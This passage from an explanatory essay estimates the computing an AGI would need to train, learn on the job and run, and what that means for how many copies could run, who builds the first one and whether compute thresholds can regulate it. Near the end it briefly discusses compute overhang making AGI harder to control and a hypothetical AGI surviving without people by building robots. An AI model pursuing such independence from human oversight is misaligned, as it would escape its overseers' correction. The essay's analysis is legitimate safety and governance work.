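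Training on the grids still helped somewhat when it was added to the text budget instead of replacing part of it. The benefit appeared with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but was gone by a billion. So practising on abstract patterns may be useful when language is as scarce as it is for a child, but it takes additional computing.

Better training rules and better-chosen text are clearer examples of saving both data and computing. Better-chosen text gave the largest gain in Patel and Han's experiments, and people also choose what to learn when they look up something they don't understand. Muon, a training rule from 2024, gets more out of each example than older rules do, but the improvement is far smaller than the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. Rules modelled on how the brain might learn have so far been worse on graphics cards, because many of them run the network several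 times before each change to the weights.

### Practising inside a learned simulation

People can think through the consequences of an action before they try it. Model-based reinforcement learning gives programs a version of this ability. A program learns a simulation of its world from experience, then uses the simulation to plan its moves or to practise without acting in the real world.

EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns a compact simulation of a video game and uses it to search through possible moves before each action. It also goes back over old experience with the latest version of its simulation to learn more from it. In its main test, it had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, and it beat that baseline on 15 games. Its results were very uneven. On *Private Eye*, where a player has to explore for a long time before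 scoring much, it scored 100, compared with a human baseline of about 70,000.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the game. It built a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside that. Programs that learned mainly by imitating recordings did worse, even with 100 times as much data. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours showed which keys and mouse movements the player had used, and the rest were plain video, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it could have learned with all of them labelled.

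Both programs need extra computing to do this, because they have to train a simulator and run a neural network for every simulated step. The extra computing is worthwhile when real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous. In mathematics and programming, where AI companies do much of their reinforcement learning, running the real program often takes less computing than predicting what it would do.

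A learned simulator doesn't close the data gap in driving either. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software in simulators they built from recorded driving, but the software still needs far more experience than a teenager does. The network in the car may be too small. One critic of Byrnes gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 16 terabytes of memory, which is over 1,000 times what Tesla's car computer has and equal to the memory of nearly 700 RTX 4090s.

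Byrnes thinks such programs are poor evidence about how people learn. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900, he would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how the program learns. People don't have time for that much simulated practice, and they take in hardly anything new while replaying a memory or a chess game in their heads. Over 18 years, a person has about 2.7 seconds for each word they meet, including time asleep. At Byrnes's 0.3 seconds per thought, that is enough for about nine thoughts per word.

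A commenter suggested to Byrnes that the brain might do more than that by running many simulations at once, much faster than real time and without the person noticing. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible. The commenter also suggested making simulation more efficient by varying the size of the steps. People plan in large steps, such as driving to the airport, and ignore the thousands of small movements involved, while most learned simulators predict one small action at a time. A program that could switch freely between large and small steps would need to simulate far fewer steps, which might save both data and computing. Researchers have built few such programs.

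The results so far compare as follows:

| Method | Effect on data | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes through the same text | Needs up to 4× less | None, compared with new text |
| Ensemble of five | Needs 3.75× less | Spends more: 80 passes in all |
| q0, 256 passes | Needs 12× less | Spends about 21× more than reading new text once |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Gets up to 60% of the gain from 20× more | Spends more, on writing the new text |
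| Cellular automata | Helps only when text is very scarce | Saves nothing at equal compute |
| EfficientZero V2 | Beats people on 15 of 26 games after two hours | Spends more per step, on search and reworking |
| Dreamer 4 | Needs over 100× less than imitation | Spends more per hour of recording, on practice in a simulator |
| Smaller batches, better-chosen text | Needs less | Saves |

### What happens to the cost of running the system?

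The computing power needed to run a model depends mainly on its size, and a more data-efficient model can be larger or smaller. At ten tokens a second, a 5-trillion-parameter model needs 1e14 FLOP/s, the same as Byrnes's figure for a human-level AGI. If developers reduce its data needs fourfold by making it 17 times larger, as the Chinchilla law would require, running it takes 17 times as much computing power. An ensemble multiplies the computing by its number of models. The best version of q0 with 256 passes combines 128 saved copies, each of which has to run for every token, though eight copies keep most of the benefit.

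Distillation can reverse much of this. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to write text for a single new model of the same size. Trained on a mixture of this text and the original, the new model reached an error of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without a teacher. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the computing to run. Even using one 300-million-parameter model to teach a fresh copy of itself lowered the error to about the limit for an infinitely large single model. In both cases the extra computing is needed only during training, and each later use takes little.

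A learner that needs less data also has less to remember. At about 4 bits of information per token, 200 million tokens contain 0.1 GB. A language model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need 400 million parameters to hold all of it. The amount of information the senses add is harder to estimate, but a system that learned from a person's experience would not have to store the whole web.

### Byrnes and his critics

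Critics of the gaming-card estimate expect data efficiency to increase the computing needed for training. They accept that some improvements save both data and computing. But once developers have used up the easy ones, the critics expect further reductions in data to require more computing per example, as simulation, search and rereading do. They also point out that EfficientZero and Dreamer learn small, closed worlds, while an AGI has to learn language, physics, social life and the use of tools.

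One such critic estimates that training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computing that the best consumer card can provide. If that card, an RTX 5090, runs for a year, the minimum is 3e24 FLOP, which is still only about 1/400 of the estimate for Mythos 5. The same critic thinks most methods that could close the data gap would take more computing than frontier models use now.

The experiments support the critics on every large gain in data efficiency measured so far. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes than they seem, because he expects training to need little computing mainly on the basis of how much computing the brain does. That total already includes whatever the brain does to learn from so little data. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he bases the claim about training from scratch on his opinions about what the brain's computations are. He also expects a new kind of algorithm, and the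 extra computing that current networks need for data efficiency is little guide to how much that algorithm would need.

This dispute depends more on how much computing the brain does than on the data gap. Spread over 20 years, 3e24 FLOP is about 5e15 FLOP/s. That is 50 times Byrnes's upper bound for the brain but only five times Carlsmith's best guess, and it is well within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17. Someone can therefore accept the brain as a guide to how much computing training needs and still conclude that one card falls short by a factor of 1,000. Byrnes's case for a single card holds only if the brain's useful computing is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range and someone finds an algorithm that uses a graphics card about as well as the brain uses its neurons.

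The critics are much less confident that a gaming card would be too weak to run an AGI that has already been trained. Developers have strong commercial reasons to compress large models after training, and a trained model needs little of the spare capacity that it needed while learning.

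## Does learning on the job raise the bill again?

Critics who accept that a gaming card might run a trained AGI assume that the AGI has finished learning. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes calls weight updates during deployment "absolutely critical for real AGI", so his 75% probability applies to a machine that keeps learning while it works. The card must therefore handle the computation for learning as well as for running the AGI.

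One critic of Byrnes thinks a gaming card might run an AGI-level model, but that the model probably couldn't improve itself much further on the same hardware.

### Is it necessary?

In continual learning, a model learns from experience after deployment and retains what it learns by changing its weights or some equivalent store. Today's models mostly lack this ability. In The Batch's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3, Runway’s Interactive Worlds, Disney’s Alliance With OpenAI*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes how developers add skills one at a time, by preparing data for each subject or building practice environments for each kind of task. He suggests that continuous learning from feedback may be one reason people can do a wider range of tasks with far less practice. Jessy Lin, a co-founder of the start-up Engram, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that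 models are already intelligent enough and that their usefulness is limited by their ability to learn the particulars of a new job. Her company works on this problem, so she has an interest in making that argument.

Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that he doubts continual learning is needed, and that leaving it out might make AI safer. He told Patel that trained models already learn very well within a context of a million tokens, and that the cost of running them is the only obstacle to longer contexts. A context of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day, which is long enough to no longer be a beginner at most jobs. The model could also keep written notes, and its developer could retrain it every few months.

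Long contexts are a poor fit for a gaming card. Epoch AI's figures for a 27-billion-parameter model imply a key-value cache of about 0.8 megabytes per token. At that rate, 15 million tokens would fill 12,000 GB, the memory of 500 RTX 4090s. Developers can shrink the cache substantially, but they would have to shrink it about a thousandfold to fit it on one card with the model.

Notes take almost no memory, but they lose things. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept only its notes than when it kept all its reasoning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares notes directly with weight updates, using eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each:

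- A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology.
- Self-distillation, which retrains the weights while holding the model close to its own earlier answers, was the only method to finish at or above the starting score in all three subjects.

Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. In a test using four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, the model had to learn what was new without disturbing the rest. Under self-distillation, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting the instructions gave the best scores on the new facts but also lowered its scores on the old ones. Reinforcement learning handled the changes best among the methods that update weights, but it did poorly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback is mostly noise.

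Notes did help with practical work in a copy of Gmail, where a playbook of past lessons raised a larger model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32% to 47%. But notes fall short in most of these settings, and no method of updating weights works in all of them. The main comparison used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a larger one might make much better use of its notes.

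### Arithmetic and replay

A system that learned from every token it processed would need three times the computing power of one that ran without learning, because each learning step adds a backward pass. Three times Byrnes's estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s is still less than half of what an RTX 4090 can do at 8 bits, if learning works at that precision.

Learning from each experience once is probably not enough. When a neural network trains on something new, the updates can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a study in which larger language models forgot more. Its own method has the model revisit experience it gathered in use. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed that storing facts also takes repetition.

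Byrnes's critic expects serious learning on the job to need planning and imagined practice as well, of the kind that Dreamer and EfficientZero do in games. Suppose a system learns from a fraction f of the tokens it meets, and for each of those it replays or imagines r more. Its computing rises by a factor of:

1 + f × (2 + 3r)

The 1 is the forward pass the system does anyway, and the 2 is the backward pass it needs in order to learn. Each extra token adds 3 because it needs both passes.

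| Extra tokens per real token (r) | Learns from everything | Learns from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 1.02× |
| 10 | 33× | 1.3× |
| 100 | 303× | 4× |

Multiplying Byrnes's estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s by 33 gives 3.3e15 FLOP/s, which would take five RTX 4090s running at their 8-bit peak. If the system learns from only 1% of its experience, one card can still do the arithmetic, even if the system goes over that 1% 100 times.

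Byrnes guesses that updating half-formed hypotheses matters for fewer than 1% of spikes, so he expects something like the right-hand column. He thinks the cortex changes only where something locally surprising or confusing has happened, and that nearly all spikes are involved in thinking rather than learning. His figure matches the table only loosely, because it is a share of spikes rather than tokens, and he offers no measurement to support it.

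The multipliers apply to estimates based on language models. A brain-based estimate already includes the replay and daydreaming that people do, so applying the multipliers to it would count that work twice. Byrnes's figure may, however, leave out the arithmetic needed to change a synapse.

### Memory for learning

Training needs much more memory than running, because the computer has to keep several numbers for every parameter. With Adam, the most common training rule, the usual set is:

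| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| The gradient (which way the weight should move) | 2 |
| A precise 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| A running average of past gradients | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model that is only being run can store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. The 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090 can therefore hold 48 billion parameters for running a model, but only 1.5 billion for training one. Both figures leave no room for the text the model is working on.

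At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 1.5 billion parameters hold about 0.4 GB, far less than the 10 GB that Byrnes once estimated for a person. Storing 10 GB takes 40 billion parameters, and training all of them takes 640 GB of memory, or 27 cards. For a system built like today's language models, this memory requirement is a more serious obstacle than the amount of computation, because running the training for longer doesn't reduce it.

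Training rules that store less would help, and so would updating the compressed weights directly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a 4-bit model that updates its own weights in sequence without changing the file its developer released. The paper focuses mainly on certification, which it describes as a tighter limit than GPU time. A released model's safety reviews, test results and official approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, they no longer describe the model in use. This would matter far more to a company than to someone with a gaming PC.

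### Copies that have learned different things

Data centres can batch users only if those users share the same weights. Once copies of the AI have learned different things in different jobs, the chips have to read a separate set of weights for each copy.

Kimi K3 needs six Blackwell Ultra chips, which a hundred users with short texts could share. If each user had a fully retrained copy, the hundred copies would need 600 chips.

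A gaming card running one AGI loses no efficiency here, because it had no other users to batch with. If the AGI follows several trains of thought at once, the card can still batch them, since they all use the same newly learned weights. The loss of efficiency therefore falls almost entirely on data centres and reduces their advantage over a card at home.

### Cheaper ways to learn

Developers can avoid much of the memory cost by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, called an adapter. In LoRA, the most common type, a layer that used to multiply its input x by a large grid of weights W now computes:

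output = xW + (xA)B

W stays fixed, and only A and B change during learning. If W is 4,096 numbers wide and 4,096 tall, it holds 16.8 million weights. At a typical setting, A is 64 numbers wide and B is 64 tall, so together they hold about 520,000, or 3% as many. A learning step also takes less computation, about twice as much as a forward pass instead of three times, because the computer doesn't calculate changes to W.

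*Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) gives the size of one such adapter as 0.34 GB. At 2 bytes each, that is 170 million numbers, and training them takes 2.7 GB of memory. An RTX 4090 could hold that alongside a 4-bit model with 30 billion parameters and have about 6 GB left for text.

If adapters hold 1 to 2 bits per number, as ordinary weights do, an adapter with 170 million numbers could record everything in 42 to 85 million tokens of text. At 30,000 tokens a day, it would take four to eight years to fill. But a new skill may need changes all over the network that a small adapter can't make, and nobody has shown that an adapter can turn a beginner into an expert the way years in a job do.

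Adapters also bring back most of the benefit of batching. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that every user's text can go through the shared weights together, while each user's adapter needs a separate calculation. Walker and Baraniuk made the separate calculation efficient for several types of adapter at once. Using the smallest types, they served up to 1,024 adapters from one 48 GB card. At 0.34 GB each, that many adapters would take up about 350 GB. With a mixture of types, generating each token took 5% to 17% longer than with LoRA alone.

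*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), however, reports that differences in adapter size and a shortage of memory can severely slow a shared system, and proposes moving adapters between machines as demand changes. Learners with different amounts of experience would create the same problem.

Some adapters need hardly any training. The Batch describes a network built by Osman Batur İnce and colleagues that generates an adapter from a few examples of a new kind of data. With 32 examples of astronomical images, the resulting system scored over 215 on a measure of caption quality, compared with 105 for the next-best method. The researchers had first trained the network on many other kinds of data, and they still did some ordinary training after it generated the adapter.

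Learning could also wait until night. A model with 20 billion parameters that handles ten tokens a second for 16 hours processes 576,000 tokens. One training pass over them takes 6 × 2e10 × 576,000 ≈ 7e16 FLOP, or 14 minutes on an RTX 4090 at its full 32-bit rate. In eight hours the card could make about 35 passes over the day's tokens. Training can process many tokens together, so memory bandwidth matters much less than when the model is generating text.

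An AGI that needs the card's whole 1e14 FLOP/s during the day could not learn from all of that day's experience overnight. One pass over 16 hours of experience would take 48 hours of computing, so in the remaining 8 hours the system could learn from only a sixth of its day. That is still far more than the 1% in Byrnes's guess.

Copies in a data centre could pool what they learn. One training pass over a day's experience from 1,000 of these 20-billion-parameter models would take about 7e19 FLOP. A single RTX 4090 would need ten days for that, but it is very little computation for a large company. Every copy could then start the next morning with the same new weights, so batching would work again. Merging adapters that have already been trained is harder. Walker and Baraniuk show that a model can apply two adapters one after the other with little extra computation, but for some types the result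 depends on the order. Even when the order doesn't matter, separately trained adapters can interfere with each other.

### Learning instead of remembering

Some recent designs keep learning as they process text, which can reduce the computing power they need. An ordinary Transformer goes back through its key-value cache for every new token, so it slows down as the text grows. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that replaces most of this work with learning. The model attends directly to only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one training step on those tokens, which compresses the older text into its weights.

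To limit the extra computation, the model updates only the last quarter of its layers, and only one type of weight within them. By the usual rule, a backward pass through a quarter of the network adds about half the computation of a forward pass. Those layers also contain a second set of weights that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Updating more often than every 1,000 tokens made training unstable and left much of the chip's capacity unused, while updating less often made the predictions worse.

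With 3 billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary Transformer and read it 2.7 times faster. But it was much worse at recalling details. In three tests that hid one item in a 128,000-token text, it found the item 3% to 6% of the time, while the ordinary model found it 64% to 99%. Training the model to learn this way also took 3.4 times as long on short texts, which developers use for most of their pretraining.

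What the model learns from one text doesn't carry over to the next unless somebody saves the changed weights. For that reason, *Nested Learning* (2025) treats this kind of training as a form of in-context learning. It proposes a network whose parts learn at different speeds. Some blocks change often to follow the current text, while others change rarely and keep older knowledge, so a slow block may still have what a fast one has lost. Only the blocks due for an update change at any moment, so each step takes fairly little compute.

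The researchers converted two Llama 3 models to this design, called Hope, by training them on another 15 billion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this training would take an RTX 4090 about 100 days at full speed. They then taught models two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model relying on its context lost almost everything it had gained from the lessons. The version of Hope with the most levels of memory did nearly as well on both languages as the ordinary model did when it learned them separately.

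The researchers left some rival methods for compressing long texts out of their comparisons, partly because Hope uses more memory than those methods. Hope's training rule may also be too slow for large networks, and the tests fall far short of learning a profession. But both designs learn continually without multiplying the computing power needed to run them by 33, and for long texts on a small card, learning may take fewer resources than a key-value cache that keeps growing.

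### Starting with less

If a model can't learn after release, its training has to cover everything any user might need, even Manchu grammar. A model that can learn could start with general skills and learn whatever else its job requires, as a new employee does.

Tandon and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their model predicted text better than the ordinary one even within the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. At that stage both models do the same calculations and differ only in their weights. Most of their model's advantage came from the earlier parts of the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a fixed model has to work for every possible continuation, while theirs only has to be good at the next stretch of text because it will adapt later. But they compared networks of equal size, so we can't tell from this result how much smaller a network could be if it learned on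 the job.

Starting with a smaller model could save a lot of computing power. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information as a person about the subjects they share, and the strongest models of 2026 are many times larger than GPT-3. But a system that starts small has to use computing power later to learn on the job what a larger model already knows, and every separate copy has to repeat that learning unless the copies pool their lessons. It is also slower and less reliable in its first weeks.

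### Thinking for longer

Long reasoning increases the computation needed to run a system, even one that never learns anything. Many current models do better when they write out thousands of tokens of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose the best. A card producing ten tokens a second then needs a long time to give even a short answer.

OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, put a ceiling on how much it wrote. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved 52.9% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 each, according to The Batch. Output cost $14 per million tokens, so:

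$1.90 ÷ $0.000014 ≈ 136,000 tokens per puzzle

The true number is somewhat lower, because some of the money went on reading the puzzle. If an equally good model fitted into 20 GB on an RTX 4090, it would take 45 minutes per puzzle at the card's limit of 50 tokens a second. If a person needs five minutes, the card is nine times too slow.

Byrnes compared one pass through GPT-3 with 0.3 seconds of human thought. Five minutes contains 1,000 such intervals, and GPT-5.2 may have used up to 136,000 passes on one puzzle, or 136 per interval. The comparison therefore underestimated how many passes a language model needs. But the model may still have done no more arithmetic than a brain. If it used 100 billion parameters for each token, which is a guess, one puzzle took up to 2.7e16 FLOP, close to the 3e16 that a brain does in five minutes at 1e14 FLOP/s.

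The card runs short of bandwidth and memory long before it runs short of arithmetic. At 0.8 megabytes per token, the cache for 136,000 tokens would take up over 100 GB. Running several short attempts in parallel uses much less bandwidth per token, because they share each reading of the weights. One long chain of reasoning can't share readings this way, since each step depends on the one before.

Adding more computing also brings smaller and smaller gains. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, solved 54.2% of the same puzzles at $15.72 per puzzle, which is eight times the price for 1.3 more percentage points.

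However, the cost of a fixed level of reasoning has fallen fast. On ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of puzzles, scoring 88% cost about $4,500 per task in late 2024. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per task, roughly 390 times less. These are prices, so they also reflect cheaper chips and business decisions, and developers have put more effort into these puzzles than into most other tasks.

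Learning on the job could reduce this computation further. A model with fixed weights has to work through the same kind of problem from scratch each time unless someone gives it notes. People reason slowly through a new kind of problem and then mostly remember how to do it. A system that trained on its own successful reasoning could do the same, and a few learning steps take far less computation than generating another 136,000 tokens.

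| Factor | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning once from every token | More computing | 3×, or 2× with an adapter |
| Ten replayed or imagined tokens for each real one | More computing | 33×, or 1.3× if the system learns from 1% of its experience |
| Training all the weights | More memory | 32× per parameter |
| Training a 0.34 GB adapter instead | More memory | About 3 GB |
| Copies that have learned different things | More chips in a data centre; no change for one AGI on one card | Up to 100× for 100 users, much less with adapters |
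| Learning from long texts instead of caching them | Less computing and memory | 2.7× faster at 128,000 tokens, with poor recall of details |
| Starting with less knowledge | Less computing and memory | Unmeasured; perhaps 10× to 100× fewer parameters |
| Long reasoning | More computing and memory | Up to 136 passes per human thought on hard puzzles |
| Cheaper reasoning at a fixed level of skill | Less computing | 390× lower price in a year on one set of puzzles |

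## Would the first such system need a data centre, and what follows if later ones do not?

Even if a gaming card can eventually run an AGI that learns on the job, the first AGI might still need a data centre. Companies with large clusters could reach human level first and reduce the computing afterwards, perhaps with the AI's help. A few large companies would then have AGI for months or years before anyone could run it at home. There might be no such interval if a small group found an algorithm that needs much less computing before anyone reached human level by scaling up.

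### Large clusters first

The research group Forethought expects large clusters to come first. Its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a scenario in which developers scale up today's methods until AI matches people at AI research. Automated researchers inside a data centre then improve AI software faster and faster. AI learns thousands of other jobs across the economy only after that.

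Today's models might need millions of worked examples to learn each of those jobs, and collecting them could take decades. Forethought expects the automated researchers to find an algorithm that learns a job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Developers could then gather the data in a few months.

An algorithm discovered on computer tasks might fail in the outside world. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both games. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. However, both methods had plenty of data in each new field, so these examples don't show that an algorithm's data efficiency will transfer too.

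Forethought admits several obstacles:

- **Data about research.** Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. They might have to record researchers' screens, or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.
- **The "paradigm tax".** Models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI has just invented has no such library, so the AI may use it less well than the old one.
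- **The human-quality ceiling.** Developers now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Beyond the level of the best experts, an AI has to produce better examples itself, which takes a lot of computing.
- **Computing.** Some improvements only pay off in larger training runs. If training compute stopped growing, software might improve half as fast, and Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

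Forethought argues that the paradigm tax and the quality ceiling would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the last. This assumes the penalty stays about the same, but it could grow if each new method is further from anything people have written about.

The need for computing power is the most important obstacle for a gaming card, because much of the past improvement in efficiency also seems to have depended on large training runs. Forethought's algorithm would need less data, but its first version could still need a data centre.

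### A small group first

Byrnes expects an algorithm that needs little computing power to come first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results of a new kind of AI to superintelligence, meaning an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this guess with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which the same advance takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the advance to take at most two years, and possibly no time if a single training run passes both points.

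He thinks language models became useful early because they imitate human text. The AI he has in mind would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, its developers would have finished most of the work. Until then, it would attract little attention and make little money.

Byrnes thinks training on a single gaming card might take many months. He expects researchers to use more like ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2022, and to finish in a couple of weeks. His estimate of a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute comes to 2e22 FLOP, which ten H100s could do in 23 days at their peak 16-bit speed. Once the method is known and developed, he thinks tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train such a system.

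Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the strongest objections in the comments under the essay. He expects the first version of any new method to be inefficient. He thinks someone with a large cluster would run that version, perhaps combined with a language model, and automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

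Byrnes had asked what could hold up progress once the new method was doing impressive things. Greenblatt answers that an early version might use computing power inefficiently, needing 1,000 times the computing a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take time. He estimates that even a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level at Go to far above the best player's. He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took years of research.

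Byrnes doubts that imitation would help the new method. He argues that a person who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it would get in the way of learning. Greenblatt replies that developers only have to find some way to use human data, and that people learn from imitation too.

Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's method is probably a collection of separate innovations, and an AI with some of them should already be useful. Someone else replied that engineers may copy the parts in a different order, and that a copied steam engine, for example, might not run at all until the last part is in place.

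Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. Byrnes's prediction allows up to two years for this transition, so the 3% covers only its fastest version.

Some of Greenblatt's own figures support Byrnes's view. In 2025 he estimated that 3e23 FLOP, which he treats as roughly a human lifetime of brain computing, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many small groups can afford experiments on that scale. Byrnes had already pointed out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones. A start-up or university group that found a better algorithm might first try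 to reach human level with the machines it had.

The first such system still seems more likely to be developed on a large cluster. Language models have become much more useful in research than Byrnes predicted, and OpenAI had about 170,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as his ten H100s. If a small group published a promising method, a large company could test it at large scale within weeks. A small group is therefore much more likely to find the method first than to build AGI first, unless nobody else notices the work until it is nearly finished.

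### How many copies could existing chips run?

The number of AGIs that could start work soon after the first one depends on how much computing each needs. Stewart Hunter and Taylor, in a project for a course on AI governance, used a simple formula:

number of copies = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per copy

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100's rating as about 15,800, measured in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. At 16 bits, that is about 1e15 FLOP/s.

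The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026). Later that year, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) gave a figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres and a forecast of 200 million by the end of 2028. If each chip counts as one H100, the 2026 total is 2e22 FLOP/s.

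The table also includes OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The first row assumes that a developer reuses the chips from a 100-day training run of 1.3e27 FLOP, the estimate for Mythos 5.

| Hardware | FLOP/s | Copies at 1e14 each (Byrnes) | Copies at 1e15 each (Carlsmith) | Copies at 3e17 each (Metaculus, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
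| Chips from one large training run | 1.5e20 | 1.5 million | 150,000 | 500 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7e21 | 17 million | 1.7 million | 5,700 |
| World, 2026 | 2e22 | 200 million | 20 million | 67,000 |
| World, end of 2028 (forecast) | 2e23 | 2 billion | 200 million | 670,000 |

If each AGI needed 1e14 FLOP/s, the world's AI chips could run more AGIs than the United States had full-time workers in 2024 (135 million), and the AGIs could work around the clock. If each needed 3e17 FLOP/s, the chips could run about as many AGIs as a large town has people, and the economy would change much more slowly.

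These are upper limits, because the formula counts only arithmetic. An H100 could do the calculations for ten copies at 1e14 FLOP/s each, but its 80 GB of memory has room for only three separate 24 GB minds. If the copies had learned different things and couldn't share weights, the 200 million would fall to about 60 million.

Newer chips are better at running models than their arithmetic rate suggests. An Epoch AI index estimates how many long tasks a chip can serve at once, taking memory and data movement into account. On this index, Nvidia's GB300 counts for eight times as much as the older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), although its lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. But in a test with Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index predicted. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*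 found that total capacity on the index grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6×.

The table leaves out gaming PCs. By early 2023, people had reportedly bought 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly for use at home. If Byrnes is right, those cards alone could run about 100,000 AGIs outside any data centre.

Chips already in place when someone finds an AGI algorithm create a compute overhang. The new algorithm could spread to them almost at once, so a larger stock of chips would make the change more sudden and harder to control. Some people therefore think AGI would be safer if it came sooner, while there are fewer chips. Byrnes gives this argument very little weight because he thinks the world already has enough chips for an enormous number of AGIs. The argument is stronger if each AGI needs 3e17 FLOP/s. The world could then run only 67,000 copies now, but ten times as many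 by the end of 2028.

The number of chips per copy also affects whether an AGI could survive without people. Byrnes imagines one robot, with a solar panel and a computer, building more robots from salvaged parts. He accepts that this would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end graphics cards. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that it would work even if each robot needed little computing power, because robots and solar panels depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

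### Rules that count chips or training compute

Governments can regulate large training runs partly because few organisations can afford them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. An RTX 4090 would need about 3,800 years to do that much computing.

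Other proposals limit the hardware itself. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* describes one from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The proposal would restrict chips made with 28-nanometre or finer manufacturing, or hardware that can do at least 15,840 trillion operations per second (about 1.6e16 FLOP/s, or 16 H100s).

How much these rules would catch depends on how much computing it takes to train an AGI:

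| Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold | Time on hardware just under the 16-H100 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2e22 FLOP (Byrnes, a thousandth of GPT-4) | 1/500 | 15 days |
| 6e23 FLOP (20 years of a brain at Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s) | 1/17 | 14 months |
| 3e24 FLOP (the critic's minimum) | 1/3 | 6 years |
| 1.3e27 FLOP (estimate for Mythos 5) | 130 times | 2,600 years |

If Byrnes is right, neither number would stop anyone from training an AGI. Even the estimate that training takes at least 1,000 times the computing a gaming card can do falls below the EU threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model. The hardware limit would hinder training more at that level, because a developer who obeyed it would need six years for one training run.

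The 28-nanometre limit is much stricter. If it applied to every chip, it would cover current gaming cards and phones, so a government would have to control hardware that people already own as well as new chips.

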